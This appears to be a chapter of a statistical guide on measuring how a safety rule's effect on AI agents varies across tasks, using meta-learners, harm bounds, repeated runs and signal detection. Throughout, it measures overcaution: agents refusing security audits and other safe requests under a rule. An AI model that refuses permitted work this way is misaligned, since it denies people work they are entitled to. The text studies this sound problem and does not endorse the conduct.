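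### Turning outcome predictions into effect predictions

Other methods, called meta-learners, can use almost any prediction model and differ in how they estimate effects from its predictions. For example, in a test that gave the rule to half of all runs, one run had the rule and failed. For tasks with the same features, a model predicts a 70% success rate with the rule and 60% without it.

An S-learner trains a single model, with the arm as one of its inputs. The analyst uses the model to predict each task's result with the rule on and with it off, and the difference is the predicted effect. If the arm matters much less than the other inputs, the model may barely use it, and all the predicted effects will be close to zero.

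A T-learner trains two models, one for each arm. Here it predicts an effect of 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, or 10 points. Each model makes its own errors, so the difference between their predictions can vary from task to task even when the rule's effect does not.

An X-learner starts with the same two models and uses them to fill in the missing outcomes. The failed run gets an estimated effect of 0 − 0.6 = −0.6, its actual result minus the predicted result without the rule. For a run without the rule, the estimated effect is the predicted result with the rule minus the actual result. The analyst then trains a new model on each set of estimated effects and averages the two models' predictions. This can help when one arm is much larger than the other.

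An R-learner subtracts what the features already predict from each run's outcome and arm value. For the failed run, the model predicted a 65% success rate averaged over both arms, so the outcome remainder is 0 − 0.65 = −0.65. The run's arm value is 1 and the average is 0.5, so the arm remainder is 0.5. The method then finds the effects that best reproduce the outcome remainders when multiplied by the arm remainders. This run alone would suggest an effect of −0.65/0.5 = −1.3.

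A doubly robust learner gives each run a score and trains a model to predict the score from the task's features. Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, give the score for a randomised test as

m(X,1) − m(X,0) + [(Z − π)/(π(1 − π))] × [Y − m(X,Z)]

where m(X,1) and m(X,0) are the predicted results with and without the rule, π is the probability of getting the rule, Z is the arm and Y is the actual result. For the failed run, the score is

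(0.7 − 0.6) + (0.5/0.25) × (0 − 0.7) = 0.1 − 1.4 = −1.3

If half of the runs have the rule and both methods start from the same predictions, the R-learner and the doubly robust learner produce the same target for every run. The targets differ when the split is uneven.

No rule can lower a success rate by 130 percentage points, so a single score is a poor estimate of the rule's effect on that run. The scores are useful because their average is right even when the predictions are wrong. Suppose the true success rates are 40% with the rule and 60% without it, so the true effect is −0.2, while the predicted effect was +0.1. Runs with the rule then have an average score of 0.1 + 2 × (0.4 − 0.7) = −0.5, runs without it average 0.1 − 2 × (0.6 − 0.6) = 0.1, and the mean of the two is −0.2, which matches the true effect.

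This works only if each run's predictions come from a model trained without that run. In cross-fitting, the analyst divides the data into, say, five parts and predicts the results in each part with a model trained on the other four. The name "doubly robust" comes from studies without random assignment, where the average is still right in large samples if either the outcome model or the model of who gets the treatment is correct. In a randomised test, the operator already knows the assignment probability.

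### Sorting tasks into bands and measuring each one

Chernozhukov and colleagues use one of these methods to train a model on one part of the data, rank the cases in the other part by predicted effect, and divide the ranking into bands. They then measure the average effect in each band by comparing the randomised arms, so they do not need to assume that the model predicts effects accurately. If the model has learned only noise, the bands will have similar measured effects.

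This table shows the method applied to invented data from 500 held-out tasks, 100 in each band. As in the first section, a tenth of the tasks are security audits and the average effect is +1.5 points, but this time nobody listed audits as a group.

| Band | Predicted effect | Measured effect | Share that are audits | Excess harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-hit fifth | −14 | −9.0 | 40% | 10.5 |
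| Second fifth | −2 | +3.5 | 6% | 4.3 |
| Third fifth | +2 | +3.0 | 2% | 2.3 |
| Fourth fifth | +6 | +5.5 | 1% | 0.8 |
| Best fifth | +15 | +4.5 | 1% | 0 |

If each measured effect has a standard error of 4 points, the 13.5-point gap between the worst and best bands is about 2.4 times its own standard error. The model has therefore found some tasks that the rule probably hurts. But it overestimated the differences, and its ranking of the other four bands is little better than chance.

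The analyst can measure the exaggeration by fitting a straight line to the measured effects as the predicted effects increase. The slope is

Cov(true effect, predicted effect)/Var(predicted effect)

A slope of 1 would mean that the predicted differences are the right size on average, and 0 would mean that they are useless. The slope across the five bands is about 0.47, so the real differences are roughly half as large as the predicted ones.

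Chernozhukov and colleagues simulated a treatment that had no effect to show why this check is necessary. A random forest trained on half of the 1,000 cases still predicted effects that varied from case to case. Correcting the predictions with the fitted line reduced their error by 68%, and by 65% on average when they repeated the simulation 1,000 times.

The last step is to compare the features of the worst-hit and best bands. In the table, audits make up 40% of the worst-hit band and 1% of the best. This suggests that the operator should test audits as a named group on new tasks. It doesn't show that being an audit causes the harm, since audits may also be longer or need more tools. Exempting the whole worst-hit band from the rule would be a poor remedy, because 60 of its 100 tasks are routine.

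#### Villages where a vaccination programme backfired

Chernozhukov and colleagues applied the method to a vaccination programme in Haryana, India, that combined small incentives, text-message reminders and local ambassadors. Their plan mentioned broad types of village features, such as assets and attitudes to vaccines, but did not single any out, because they had no theory of where the programme would work best.

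In villages without the programme, an average of 7.3 children completed the vaccination schedule each month, and the programme raised this by about 2.8. In the fifth of villages where it worked best, the gain was 13.2. In the fifth where it worked worst, completions fell by 8.0 (95% interval 2.6 to 13.4). Vaccination rates had started higher in the worst fifth, where 24% of older children had received the measles vaccine by 15 months of age, compared with 13% in the best fifth. One possible explanation is that small payments weakened the motivation of parents who already wanted to vaccinate their children.

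The data covered 843 village-months but only 103 villages, of which 25 had the full programme. Each fifth of the villages would include only about five with the programme, so the sizes of the gains and losses are less certain than the number of observations suggests. A second model, a neural network, ranked the villages differently, but the worst fifth still had an estimated loss of 6.6 and the best fifth an estimated gain of 11.2.

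#### Why one split is not enough

A lucky split of the data can make a search look successful, and an analyst could try several splits and report the best. Chernozhukov and colleagues repeated their analysis with 250 random splits and reported the median estimates and p-values. An earlier version of their paper, *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues, 2017), doubles the median p-value to be safe. The doubled value is below 0.05 only if the median is below 0.025, which requires at least half of the splits to have p-values that low. If there is no effect, each split has a 2.5% chance of such a p-value, so the chance that at least half of them do is at most 0.025/0.5 = 5%, however similar the splits are.

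*Comment on "Sequential Validation of Treatment Heterogeneity"* (2025) warns that rotating parts of the data until every case has been used for both training and testing, then pooling the test results, can distort the rate of false positives. A sequential approach avoids this problem by training on the first third of the data and testing on the second, then training on the first two thirds and testing on the last. In 10,000 simulations, it detected real differences more often than a single split that used two thirds of the data for training.

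### Is the ranking useful at all?

Five bands are convenient, but each holds 20% of tasks, so a loss confined to 3% of tasks would be diluted. The rank-weighted measures of Yadlowsky and colleagues use the whole ranking instead. They were designed to find the people who benefit most from a treatment, but they work equally well for finding harm if the operator ranks tasks from the worst predicted effect to the best.

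For each fraction u, the analyst subtracts the measured effect among the worst-ranked fraction u of tasks from the average effect on all tasks. The last column of the table shows this difference at the end of each band. Among the worst-ranked 40%, the average effect is (−9.0 + 3.5)/2 = −2.75, which is about 4.3 points below the overall average of +1.5. If the ranking is useless, every difference should be zero except for noise.

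The simplest summary of these values is their average, the AUTOC, which is about 3.6 points here. The Qini coefficient multiplies each value by its share u before averaging, which gives about 1.2. The worst-hit band contributes 59% of the AUTOC but only 36% of the Qini coefficient, so the AUTOC is more sensitive to harm concentrated at the top of the ranking. In simulations with 400 cases, Yadlowsky and colleagues found that the AUTOC had an advantage when only about 10% of cases were affected, and that the Qini coefficient could do better when more than half were. An operator worried that a rule blocks a few kinds of work should therefore choose the AUTOC, and do so before seeing the results.

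To test whether the value could be due to chance, the analyst recalculates it on many random halves of the data and uses the spread of the results as the standard error. Yadlowsky and colleagues found no significant evidence of varying effects in two large trials of blood pressure treatment, but strong evidence in a large advertising trial.

An operator could also rank tasks without a causal forest, either by how many security terms they contain or by how often agents fail them without the rule, and compare these rankings with the forest's on the same held-out tasks. If counting security terms works as well as the forest, the operator should use the count, which is easier to compute and explain.

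A value near zero may mean that the effect is the same everywhere, or that it varies and the ranking missed it. The randomisation test of Guo and colleagues does not need a ranking. It subtracts a trial value for the effect from every run with the rule, then checks whether knowing which runs had the rule still helps to predict the results. It repeats this for a range of trial values and reports the largest p-value, so it finds variation only when no single effect fits the data. The test suits scores on a continuous scale better than yes-or-no results, because subtracting 5 points from a 0 or a 1 gives a result that no run without the rule could have had.

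### Why averaging the predictions can mislead

An operator with a model that predicts a safety rule's effect on every task can average those predictions for each customer or type of work. *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Persson, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) shows that these averages can be wrong even when the model does well overall.

Suppose the true effects are +5 points on routine tasks and −30 on audits, and audits are a tenth of all tasks. Prediction models usually pull extreme estimates towards the average to avoid fitting noise. A model that halved every difference from the average would predict +3.25 for routine tasks and −14.25 for audits. The overall average would still be exactly right:

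0.9 × 3.25 + 0.1 × (−14.25) = +1.5

But a report based on these predictions would show less than half of the harm to audits. Telling the model which tasks are audits does not guarantee a better estimate. Persson and colleagues simulated a trial with groups of 150 and 100 people and gave the group labels to a causal forest and to S-, T-, X- and doubly robust learners. All of them produced biased group averages, and the direction and size of the bias varied between methods. One simulation this small can't show how common the problem is, but their data from a travel website suggest that it also occurs in practice.

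Their test compares the model's average prediction for a group with the effect measured directly from the randomised arms:

B = average predicted effect − measured effect

The test detects bias at the 5% level if B is more than about 1.96 times its standard error. Rounding the prediction for audits to −14 gives B = −14 − (−30) = +16, which is 2.7 times its standard error of 6.

Subtracting all of B from each prediction would also subtract the noise in B, which can make small groups worse. Persson and colleagues therefore subtract γ × B, where

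γ = b²/(b² + σ²)

Here b is the true bias and σ is the standard error of its estimate. Using 16 for b and 6 for σ gives γ ≈ 0.88, which moves the average prediction for audits from −14 to −28. The analyst then needs fresh data to check whether the correction worked, because the measured effect was already used to set the correction's size.

Booking.com, an online travel company, supplied data from an A/B test in early 2020 with 18.5 million user sessions in each arm. Some users saw an offer of a free benefit if they completed a hotel booking. The company already had a model, trained on the same kind of test a year earlier, that predicted the offer's effect on each user. Its predictions, averaged by country, varied much less than the measured effects.

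Persson and colleagues report the errors in standard deviations of the measured country effects. The errors ranged from about −2 to more than +4 for the smallest countries, and stayed between −1 and +1 for the five largest, which supplied over 75% of the sessions. Some of the spread among small countries is probably noise in the measured effects, since even large tests contain few sessions from some places. Correcting the predictions reduced the largest upward error from more than 4 to just over 1. Subtracting all of B also made the largest downward error worse by nearly 1, while the more cautious corrections did not.

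A corrected model is not always better for choosing individual cases. Persson and colleagues used predictions on a second data set, 14 million records from the company Criteo, to decide who should see an advertisement. Subtracting the whole of B caused the largest loss of profit. The correction is the same for everyone in a group, so it never changes the ranking within the group, but it can move people across the threshold for seeing the advertisement.

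Averages are even less reliable for relative effects. Suppose a rule raises the success rate from 10% to 20% on one task and leaves it at 90% on another. The ratios are 2 and 1, with an average of 1.5, but the overall success rate rises only from 50% to 55%, a ratio of 1.1. To recover the correct figure, the analyst has to weight each ratio by the success rate without the rule:

(0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1)/(0.1 + 0.9) = 1.1

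An operator with a randomised test can usually avoid these problems by reporting the measured effect for each named group and using the model only to look for new groups.

### Reducing a forest to a few readable groups

An engineer can act much more easily on a description such as "audits that need network access" than on a forest's prediction of −14 points for a particular task. A single causal tree produces such descriptions, but small changes in the data can produce a different tree.

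In *Distilling heterogeneous treatment effects*, Huang, Tang and Kenney (2026) combine the two approaches. They first predict the effect on each case with a forest or another flexible model (the "teacher") that wasn't trained on that case. Then they fit a short decision tree (the "student") to these predictions. The teacher smooths out much of the noise in the results, so the tree's splits should be more stable. Finally, they measure the effect in each of the tree's groups on data that neither model has used.

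Huang and colleagues choose a teacher by repeating the procedure and comparing how similar the resulting groups are. They base their index on the Jaccard measure, which divides the number of cases two groups share by the number in at least one of them. If one run puts 80 tasks in the worst group, another puts 90 there, and 70 are in both, the similarity is 70/100 = 0.7. An operator should be reluctant to write an exemption for a group whose membership changes greatly between runs.

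In a trial of HIV treatments, Huang and colleagues found that their method produced more stable and clinically relevant groups than the leading alternatives. They also prove that it recovers the best groups as the sample grows, assuming there is a single best way to divide the cases. If a rule affects every task equally, there are no differing groups to find, but the tree may still divide the predictions into groups that look meaningful. A rule can also have similar effects across stable groups, so the operator still has to measure its effect in each group on held-out tasks.

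### Where AI agents cause trouble

Most of these methods assume that each case is a separate draw from a large population, but a test of AI agents can have 24,000 runs from only 12 agents and 200 tasks. If half of the tasks are used for training, 100 remain for validation, or 20 in each of the five bands. If the standard deviation between tasks is 20 points, as assumed in the section on design, the estimated effect in each band would have a standard error of about 5 points. The operator would have an 80% chance of detecting harm in the worst band only if the rule lowered success there by about 14 points.

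Features of the agents are a bigger problem than features of the tasks. Six agents can be divided into two groups in only 31 ways. A forest might find that a rule hurts agents with open weights, but any other trait that only those agents share would explain the result equally well. Giving the forest each agent's name is safer than giving it the agent's traits, and so is searching for task features that matter within each agent. Predicting how an untested agent will respond requires evidence from many more agents.

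#### Runs of one task on both sides of the split

Suppose an analyst randomly splits the runs between training and validation data, and each set contains some runs of task 17. If task 17 is the only one with a prompt of 1,483 characters, the forest can use the prompt's length to identify it and learn how the rule affects that task. The validation runs of task 17 will then confirm the forest's prediction, even though the prediction gives no information about new tasks.

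All runs of a task, by every agent and in both arms, should be in the same part of the data, either training or validation. The same applies to nearly identical tasks, such as bugs from one code repository or requests written from one template. The GAP benchmark has two wordings of each request, so a split by prompt could put one wording in training and the other in validation. An analyst who resamples the data to calculate standard errors should also draw whole tasks rather than single runs.

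#### Features recorded after the rule took effect

A forest can also wrongly identify a group as harmed if the inputs include something that the rule changes, such as the number of tool calls. Sorting runs by such a feature makes the arms incomparable, as discussed in the section on outcomes. The forest can still pass every check in this section, including validation on held-out data, because the rule changes the feature in the validation runs as well.

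This mistake is easy to miss when an AI model labels the tasks. If the model reads the full log of each run, it may be more likely to label a task "security" when the agent has refused it as dangerous. The rule causes more refusals, so more failed runs would be labelled "security" when the rule is on. Security tasks would then appear more affected than other tasks, even if the rule raised refusals equally for all of them. Labelling each task once, from the request alone, avoids this.

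### When a simple interaction table is better

With a few hundred tasks and a handful of agents, the operator will usually learn more from a table with a row for each task type and a column for each agent than from a machine learning model. Each cell shows a measured effect and its standard error, so a reader can check it without trusting a model. *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022) warns that machine learning may fail to find varying effects in a small sample with many features. If the operator already suspects that a particular group is affected, using a forest to rediscover that group would waste data.

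The corrections and shrinkage described for named groups also apply to the table's cells. If the cells are too noisy, the analyst can merge similar task types.

A search is more worthwhile when the operator has thousands of different tasks and suspects that features matter in combination. Suppose a rule lowers success by 40 points on audits of live systems and has no effect on other audits. If 10% of audits involve a live system, the table will show a loss of only 4 points for audits. It will not show where that loss comes from unless somebody thinks to add a row for live systems.

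## Bounding the share of cases made worse off

A rule can help a group of tasks on average and still ruin some of them. A randomised test can only bound the share made worse off, which is the fraction of cases that would end acceptably without the rule and badly with it (Y(0) = 1 and Y(1) = 0). If nothing in the records distinguishes these cases from the rest, neither a table nor a causal forest will identify them.

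### What two success rates reveal

Some cases succeed with or without the rule, and some fail either way. The rule helps a case that succeeds only with it and harms a case that succeeds only without it. Let p0 be the success rate without the rule, p1 the success rate with it, b the share of cases helped and h the share harmed. Cases that succeed either way count towards both p0 and p1, so they cancel out in the difference:

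p1 − p0 = b − h

The test therefore measures only the gap between b and h. Since b cannot be negative, h is at least p0 − p1. Every harmed case succeeds without the rule, so h is at most p0. Every harmed case also fails with the rule, so h is at most 1 − p1. Together,

max(0, p0 − p1) ≤ h ≤ min(p0, 1 − p1)

If success rises from 60% to 70%, the share made worse off can be anything from 0 to 30%. This table shows the two extremes for 100 cases:

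| Kind of case | Least harm | Most harm |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds either way | 60 | 30 |
| Helped by the rule | 10 | 40 |
| Harmed by the rule | 0 | 30 |
| Fails either way | 30 | 0 |

In both columns, 60 cases succeed without the rule and 70 with it, so a larger test would not narrow the range.

A change with no average effect may still do harm. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, points out that if half of the users in each arm of an A/B test click, the change may have harmed anywhere from none to half of the users.

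The data determine the share exactly only if, among cases with the same recorded features, the result in at least one arm is certain. Such certainty is rare in medicine but less rare with AI agents. For example, if a rule makes an agent refuse every security audit, then p1 = 0 for audits and both limits equal p0. The rule has therefore harmed exactly those audits that would have succeeded without it.

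A filter that only blocks requests is even easier to study. The operator can run the agent without the filter and record which requests the filter would have blocked. This shows both outcomes of every run, so Hu and colleagues could count the 577 useful answers their filter removed. An instruction in the prompt is harder to study because it can change everything the agent does afterwards.

### Narrowing the range with task features

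An analyst who knows something about each case can calculate the limits within groups and then average them. Suppose the cases in the last example fall into two groups:

| Group | Share of cases | Success without the rule | Success with the rule | Least harmed | Most harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| B | 20% | 60% | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| All | 100% | 60% | 70% | 6% | 28% |

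The new lower limit is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 30 = 6%, and the new upper limit is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 60 = 28%. The rule therefore ruined at least 6% of cases, which the overall rates did not show.

The lower limit comes entirely from group B, which loses 30 points and makes up a fifth of the cases. Kallus notes that this limit always consists of the losses in groups with a negative average effect. If the features don't identify any such group, the lower limit is zero.

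Splitting the cases into groups lowers the upper limit only if p0 is less than 1 − p1 in some groups and greater in others. In the first section's example, success went from 80% to 85% on routine tasks and from 80% to 50% on audits. Separating routine tasks from audits raises the lower limit from 0% to 3%, but the upper limit stays at 18.5% because p0 is greater than 1 − p1 in both groups.

In *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning*, Liang and Wu (2025) prove that dividing cases into at most four groups is enough to get the narrowest range for the share made worse off that the recorded features allow. The groups depend on whether the effect is positive or negative, and on whether p0 and p1 add up to more or less than 100%. Because the true rates for each kind of case are unknown, Liang and Wu use a prediction model to assign cases to the groups, then measure success in each group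 on data the model has not seen.

Calculating the limits directly from the model's predictions is riskier. In one set of simulated trials with 500 cases each, the true share harmed was 19.7%. The range calculated from a nearest-neighbour model's predictions averaged 3.0% to 12.4% and contained the true share in only 0.1% of trials. When the same model was used only to form the groups, the range averaged 7.3% to 20.4% and contained the true share in 62% of trials. Many of the remaining misses occurred because the true share was so close to the upper limit that a small sampling error could exclude it. The operator should therefore report a confidence interval that extends beyond the estimated range.

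Liang and Wu also applied the method to a trial of HIV treatments. Adding a second drug increased by 11.9 percentage points the share of patients whose immune cell counts improved after about 20 weeks. If patient features are ignored, the share harmed could be anywhere from 0% to 43.6%. Including those features in one model narrowed the range to between 0.4% and 31.8%. Allowing for sampling error returned the lower limit to zero, so the trial provided no firm evidence that the second drug harmed anyone.

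Kallus found clearer evidence in data on job-seekers in France, some of whom had received counselling from a public or a private provider. Replacing private counselling with public counselling slightly raised the average chance of finding work within six months. When the calculation ignored job-seekers' personal features, the lower limit on the share of people harmed was zero. When it included them, both the lower limit and the bottom of its confidence interval were above zero, so the change would have kept some people from finding work in that time. Kallus could not identify those people. An analyst can describe groups with a negative predicted effect, but not everyone in them is harmed, and some people outside them may be.

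### Harm through different pathways

A rule can affect the result both directly and through something else it changes. For example, an instruction to confirm authorisation before every tool call may make an agent more cautious, and the extra calls may use up its time limit. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) defines a separate share of cases harmed for each pathway. Direct harm occurs if the rule would make the result worse even if the number of tool calls stayed the same as without the rule. Indirect harm occurs if, with the rule already in place, the result would get worse when the number of calls changes to its level under the rule.

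The rule's direct and indirect effects can cancel out in each task. Suppose half of the tasks succeed without the rule, would fail under it with the old number of calls, and succeed under it with the new number. The other half fail without the rule, would succeed under it with the old number of calls, and fail under it with the new number. The rule changes no final result, so the total share harmed is zero, but the direct and indirect shares are both 50%. If the operator later stopped the extra calls, the first half of the tasks would start to fail.

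Yan and colleagues applied the method to a US experiment that offered poor families housing vouchers to help them move to less poor neighbourhoods. They estimated that the offer worsened the mental health of between 34% and 48% of adults, and that it harmed between 32% and 46% through pathways other than neighbourhood poverty. Their range for harm through neighbourhood poverty, 4% to 94%, is too wide to be useful.

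The other figures also need care, because the outcome was a score for psychological distress and any worsening counted as harm, however small. Separating the pathways also requires assuming that no unrecorded factor affected both where people lived and how distressed they were, which randomising the vouchers does not guarantee. An operator that can also randomise the number of tool calls is in a better position.

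### Running the same task many times

An agent, unlike a patient, can start the same task afresh hundreds of times both with and without the rule, so the operator can estimate its success probability on that task under each condition. If the rule lowers that probability from 90% to 40% on a customer's audit, the operator can measure the drop without assuming anything about unseen outcomes.

We still cannot measure harm to a single run. If an agent succeeds on a task 50% of the time in both arms, the share of its runs that the rule harmed could be anything from 0 to 50%. Using the same random seed in both arms does not solve this, because the rule changes the text the model reads, so the same random numbers no longer lead to the same words.

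Repeated runs can, however, help the operator to investigate a complaint. Suppose a run failed under the rule, and replaying the task gives a success rate of 90% without the rule and 10% with it. The rule must harm at least 80% of runs on this task, and 90% of runs fail with it. The chance that the failed run would have succeeded without the rule is therefore at least

(0.9 − 0.1)/0.9 ≈ 89%

*Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) studies this quantity, called the probability of necessity, along with the share harmed.

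#### Why flips are misleading

An operator might be tempted to run every task once in each arm and count the flips from success to failure. But two separate runs can differ by chance. A flip from success to failure has probability

p0 × (1 − p1)

where p0 and p1 are now the success probabilities of one agent on one task. If both are 50%, this happens in 25% of pairs although nothing has changed. Watson and Beckers get the same figure for a treatment that does nothing, in a model where chance still affects the outcome after every cause is accounted for.

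Such flips would be common in practice. One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested would have both successes and failures in five attempts on 37.4% of tasks. For a task with success probability p, the chance of such a mixed result is

5q(1 − q), where q = p(1 − p)

and q is also the chance of a flip from success to failure between two identical runs. Since q is never above 1/4, its average must be between 37.4/5 ≈ 7.5% and 37.4/3.75 ≈ 10%. On their 500 tasks, an operator comparing two single runs of this agent would find about 37 to 50 tasks that had apparently broken, with no change to the agent at all.

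Counting the tasks whose measured success rate fell can be even worse. With five runs per arm and a true success rate of 50% in both arms, 38% of tasks would appear to get worse and another 38% would appear to improve.

Counting flips can also miss a large effect. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success on every task. One rule has no effect. Another raises the chance to 90% on a fifth of the tasks, lowers it to 10% on another fifth and leaves the rest unchanged. Under either rule, 25% of pairs flip from success to failure.

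#### A correction from repeated runs

The operator can separate the effect of the rule from chance by checking how often runs disagree within each arm. For one agent on one task, let B be the share of pairs with different results when one run comes from each arm. Let W0 be the same share when both runs come from the arm without the rule, and W1 when both come from the arm with it. On average, these shares are

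B = p0(1 − p1) + p1(1 − p0)

W0 = 2p0(1 − p0)

W1 = 2p1(1 − p1)

and subtracting the average disagreement within the arms leaves

B − (W0 + W1)/2 = (p1 − p0)²

This is zero if the rule did not change the success probability. If s of R runs in an arm succeed, the share of pairs of runs with different outcomes within that arm is 2s(R − s)/[R(R − 1)], so each arm needs at least two runs. The result for a single task is noisy and can be negative, but its average over many tasks, M, is a sound estimate of the mean squared change. In the example, M is 0 for the rule that does nothing. For the other rule, B and W0 are both 0.5 and W1 is 0.372, so M = 0.064.

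M also puts limits on the average loss. Let L be the average fall in success probability, counting a task that improves or stays the same as zero. The average size of the change, ignoring its direction, is the average gain plus L, and the average effect τ is the average gain minus L. So L is half the difference between the average size and τ. No change can exceed 1, so squaring never makes one larger, and the average size is at least M. It is also at most √M, which gives

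(M − τ)/2 ≤ L ≤ (√M − τ)/2

with everything expressed as a proportion. L also cannot be less than −τ, which gives a better lower limit when the average effect is strongly negative.

In the example, τ = 0 and M = 0.064, so L is between 3.2% and 12.6%. Its true value is 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%. By the same reasoning as for groups A and B, L is also the smallest share of runs that the rule can have harmed. The operator could therefore conclude, without knowing the true success rates, that the second rule harmed at least 3.2% of runs, subject to sampling error. The operator can estimate that error by resampling whole tasks.

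This correction measures the harm across all the tasks. To show that a particular task got worse, the operator still has to run it many more times.

### The dispute over unobservable harm

Two rules could each raise success from 60% to 70%, with one harming no cases and the other harming 30% of them. Medical researchers disagree about whether that difference should affect a decision when nobody can observe it. *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2023) distinguishes two meanings of harm. In the counterfactual sense, a treatment harms a patient who would have done better without it. In the interventionist sense, it does harm if patients with the same relevant features do worse on average with it than without it.

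In *Personalized Decision Making*, Mueller and Pearl (2022) argue that doctors make better decisions if they consider how an individual would respond to each treatment, and that combining a trial with records of ordinary practice can reveal more about this than a trial alone. Their example is an invented drug for a deadly disease. In the trial, 49% of men survive with the drug and 21% without it, so the share of all men who would live without the drug but die with it could be from 0 to 21%.

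Combining the trial with records of ordinary practice gives the share of men the drug would kill. When men choose for themselves, 70% take the drug and 70% of those survive, so 49% of all men take it and survive. But the trial found that only 49% survive when everyone takes it. The 30% who avoid the drug would therefore all die if they took it. Without it, 70% of them survive, so the drug would kill 21% of all men, although it raises overall survival by 28 points.

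Mueller and Pearl took this as proof that decision-makers need counterfactual reasoning. Sarvet and Stensrud replied that an ordinary group comparison finds the same harm if the analyst treats a man's choice as one of his features. In their *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), they calculate that the drug raises survival by 70 percentage points among men who would choose it and lowers it by 70 percentage points among the rest. They also prove that, with the same data, a counterfactual analysis detects harm exactly when an interventionist analysis finds a group that does worse on average.

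Operators could use the same idea. Teams that can switch a rule on or off may know things about their work that the logs omit. Combining records of their choices with a randomised test could show whether the rule hurts the teams that would have declined it, provided the tested tasks resemble those in the records.

The proof covers only whether an analyst can detect harm, so the two sides can still disagree about what to do when the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is high. Some supporters of the counterfactual approach want to count ruining a good outcome as worse than failing to prevent a bad one, citing the maxim "first, do no harm". *Counterfactual harm* (2022) measures harm against a default action, such as giving no treatment. Supporters also point out that courts ask whether a patient would have avoided injury "but for" a doctor's actions.

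Sarvet and Stensrud object that if the outcome is death, giving extra weight to harm will generally cause more deaths than minimising deaths would. They add that nobody can check afterwards which patients a treatment harmed, so the policy can't be evaluated by its own standard. When the limits are wide, the decision also depends on how the analyst handles the uncertainty, for instance by preparing for the worst case or minimising the greatest possible regret. Sarvet and Stensrud also argue that a doctor is legally liable only if the injury was certain with the treatment and would certainly not have happened without it. In that case, the success rates in the two arms already settle the question.

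Sarvet and Stensrud do not endorse either approach. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, go further and call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided". Mueller and Pearl compare counterfactuals to imaginary numbers, which help mathematicians solve problems about real numbers. Sarvet and Stensrud answer that mathematicians have long looked for ways to do without imaginary numbers.

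Watson and Beckers defend the counterfactual approach on practical grounds. A decision-maker does not need to know the exact share harmed if the upper limit is low enough. They lower that limit by assuming that the treatment never reduces anyone's probability of success, and that chance acts independently in the two arms. If success rises from 60% to 70%, the upper limit then falls from 30% to

(0.6 × 0.3)/(0.6 + 0.3) = 20%

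Doctors can rarely check the first assumption for each patient, but an operator can test it on each task by repeating runs. The result also shows a weakness in the definition, because up to 20% of cases still count as harmed by chance even though the treatment is assumed to have made nobody's chances worse. Watson and Beckers acknowledge this and suggest using as a baseline the harm that an ineffective treatment would appear to cause.

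For AI agents, this is a good reason to base decisions on success probabilities. If the success probability of a customer's audit falls from 90% to 40%, the operator can confirm the loss, look for its cause and check whether a new version of the rule fixes it. The operator can't do this for a single run that would have succeeded by luck. But some tasks, such as a negotiation with a real person, cannot be repeated from the same starting point. For those, the operator, like a doctor, has only the limits from the randomised test.

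## Predicting which agents and tasks a rule will move most

The methods so far measure a rule's effect on agents and tasks that the operator has already tested. But operators adopt new models every few months, and customers bring new kinds of work. An operator could use a forecast of the rule's effect to decide which combinations of agent and task to test first. A refusal rate reflects both how well an agent tells unsafe requests from safe ones and how readily it refuses any request, so it helps to begin by separating the two.

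### Judgement and readiness to refuse

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, measures the two separately. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that an agent refuses and FA the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z turns a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) = 0, z(84%) ≈ 1 and z(16%) ≈ −1. Discriminability is

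d' = z(H) − z(FA)

and the refusal criterion is

c = −[z(H) + z(FA)]/2

One way to picture this is that the agent gives each request a danger score and refuses if the score is above a threshold. The scores of safe and unsafe requests form two normal curves of equal width. The distance between their centres is d', and c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint. Lowering the threshold makes the agent refuse more requests, both safe and unsafe.

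Suppose a rule lowers c from 0.5 to 0.2 in two agents and leaves d' unchanged. With Φ as the reverse of z, the refusal rates are H = Φ(d'/2 − c) and FA = Φ(−d'/2 − c):

| Agent | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| d' = 2 | 69.1% → 78.8% | 6.7% → 11.5% |
| d' = 1 | 50.0% → 61.8% | 15.9% → 24.2% |

The same rule raises over-refusal by 8.3 points in the agent that is worse at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, and by 4.8 points in the other. The weaker agent also stops more additional unsafe requests, but with equal numbers of safe and unsafe requests, it refuses 71 more safe requests for every 100 more unsafe ones, compared with 50 for the stronger agent. If only 1% of requests are unsafe, the weaker agent refuses about 70 more safe requests for each additional unsafe one it stops, and the stronger agent refuses about 49.

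A fall in c adds the same amount to z(FA) whatever the agent's discriminability, which gives a simple forecast:

new FA = Φ(z(old FA) + fall in c)

The operator therefore needs only the agent's current over-refusal rate and an estimate of how far its criterion will fall to predict the rise in over-refusal. An agent with d' = 1 and c = 1 goes from 6.7% to 11.5%, the same as the stronger agent in the table, although it stops far fewer unsafe requests. Low discriminability predicts a large rise only among agents that start with similar criteria.

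The forecast assumes that the rule leaves d' unchanged and lowers c by about the same amount in every agent. The first assumption was roughly right in one recent experiment. In *The Safety Operator*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026) gave Google's small Gemma 3 1B model a one-sentence instruction to be helpful and honest and to refuse dangerous requests. Successful attacks fell from 26.5% to 13.8%, and over-refusal rose from 11.6% to 19.6%. If every failed attack is counted as a refusal, c fell by about 0.40 and d' rose by only about 0.12.

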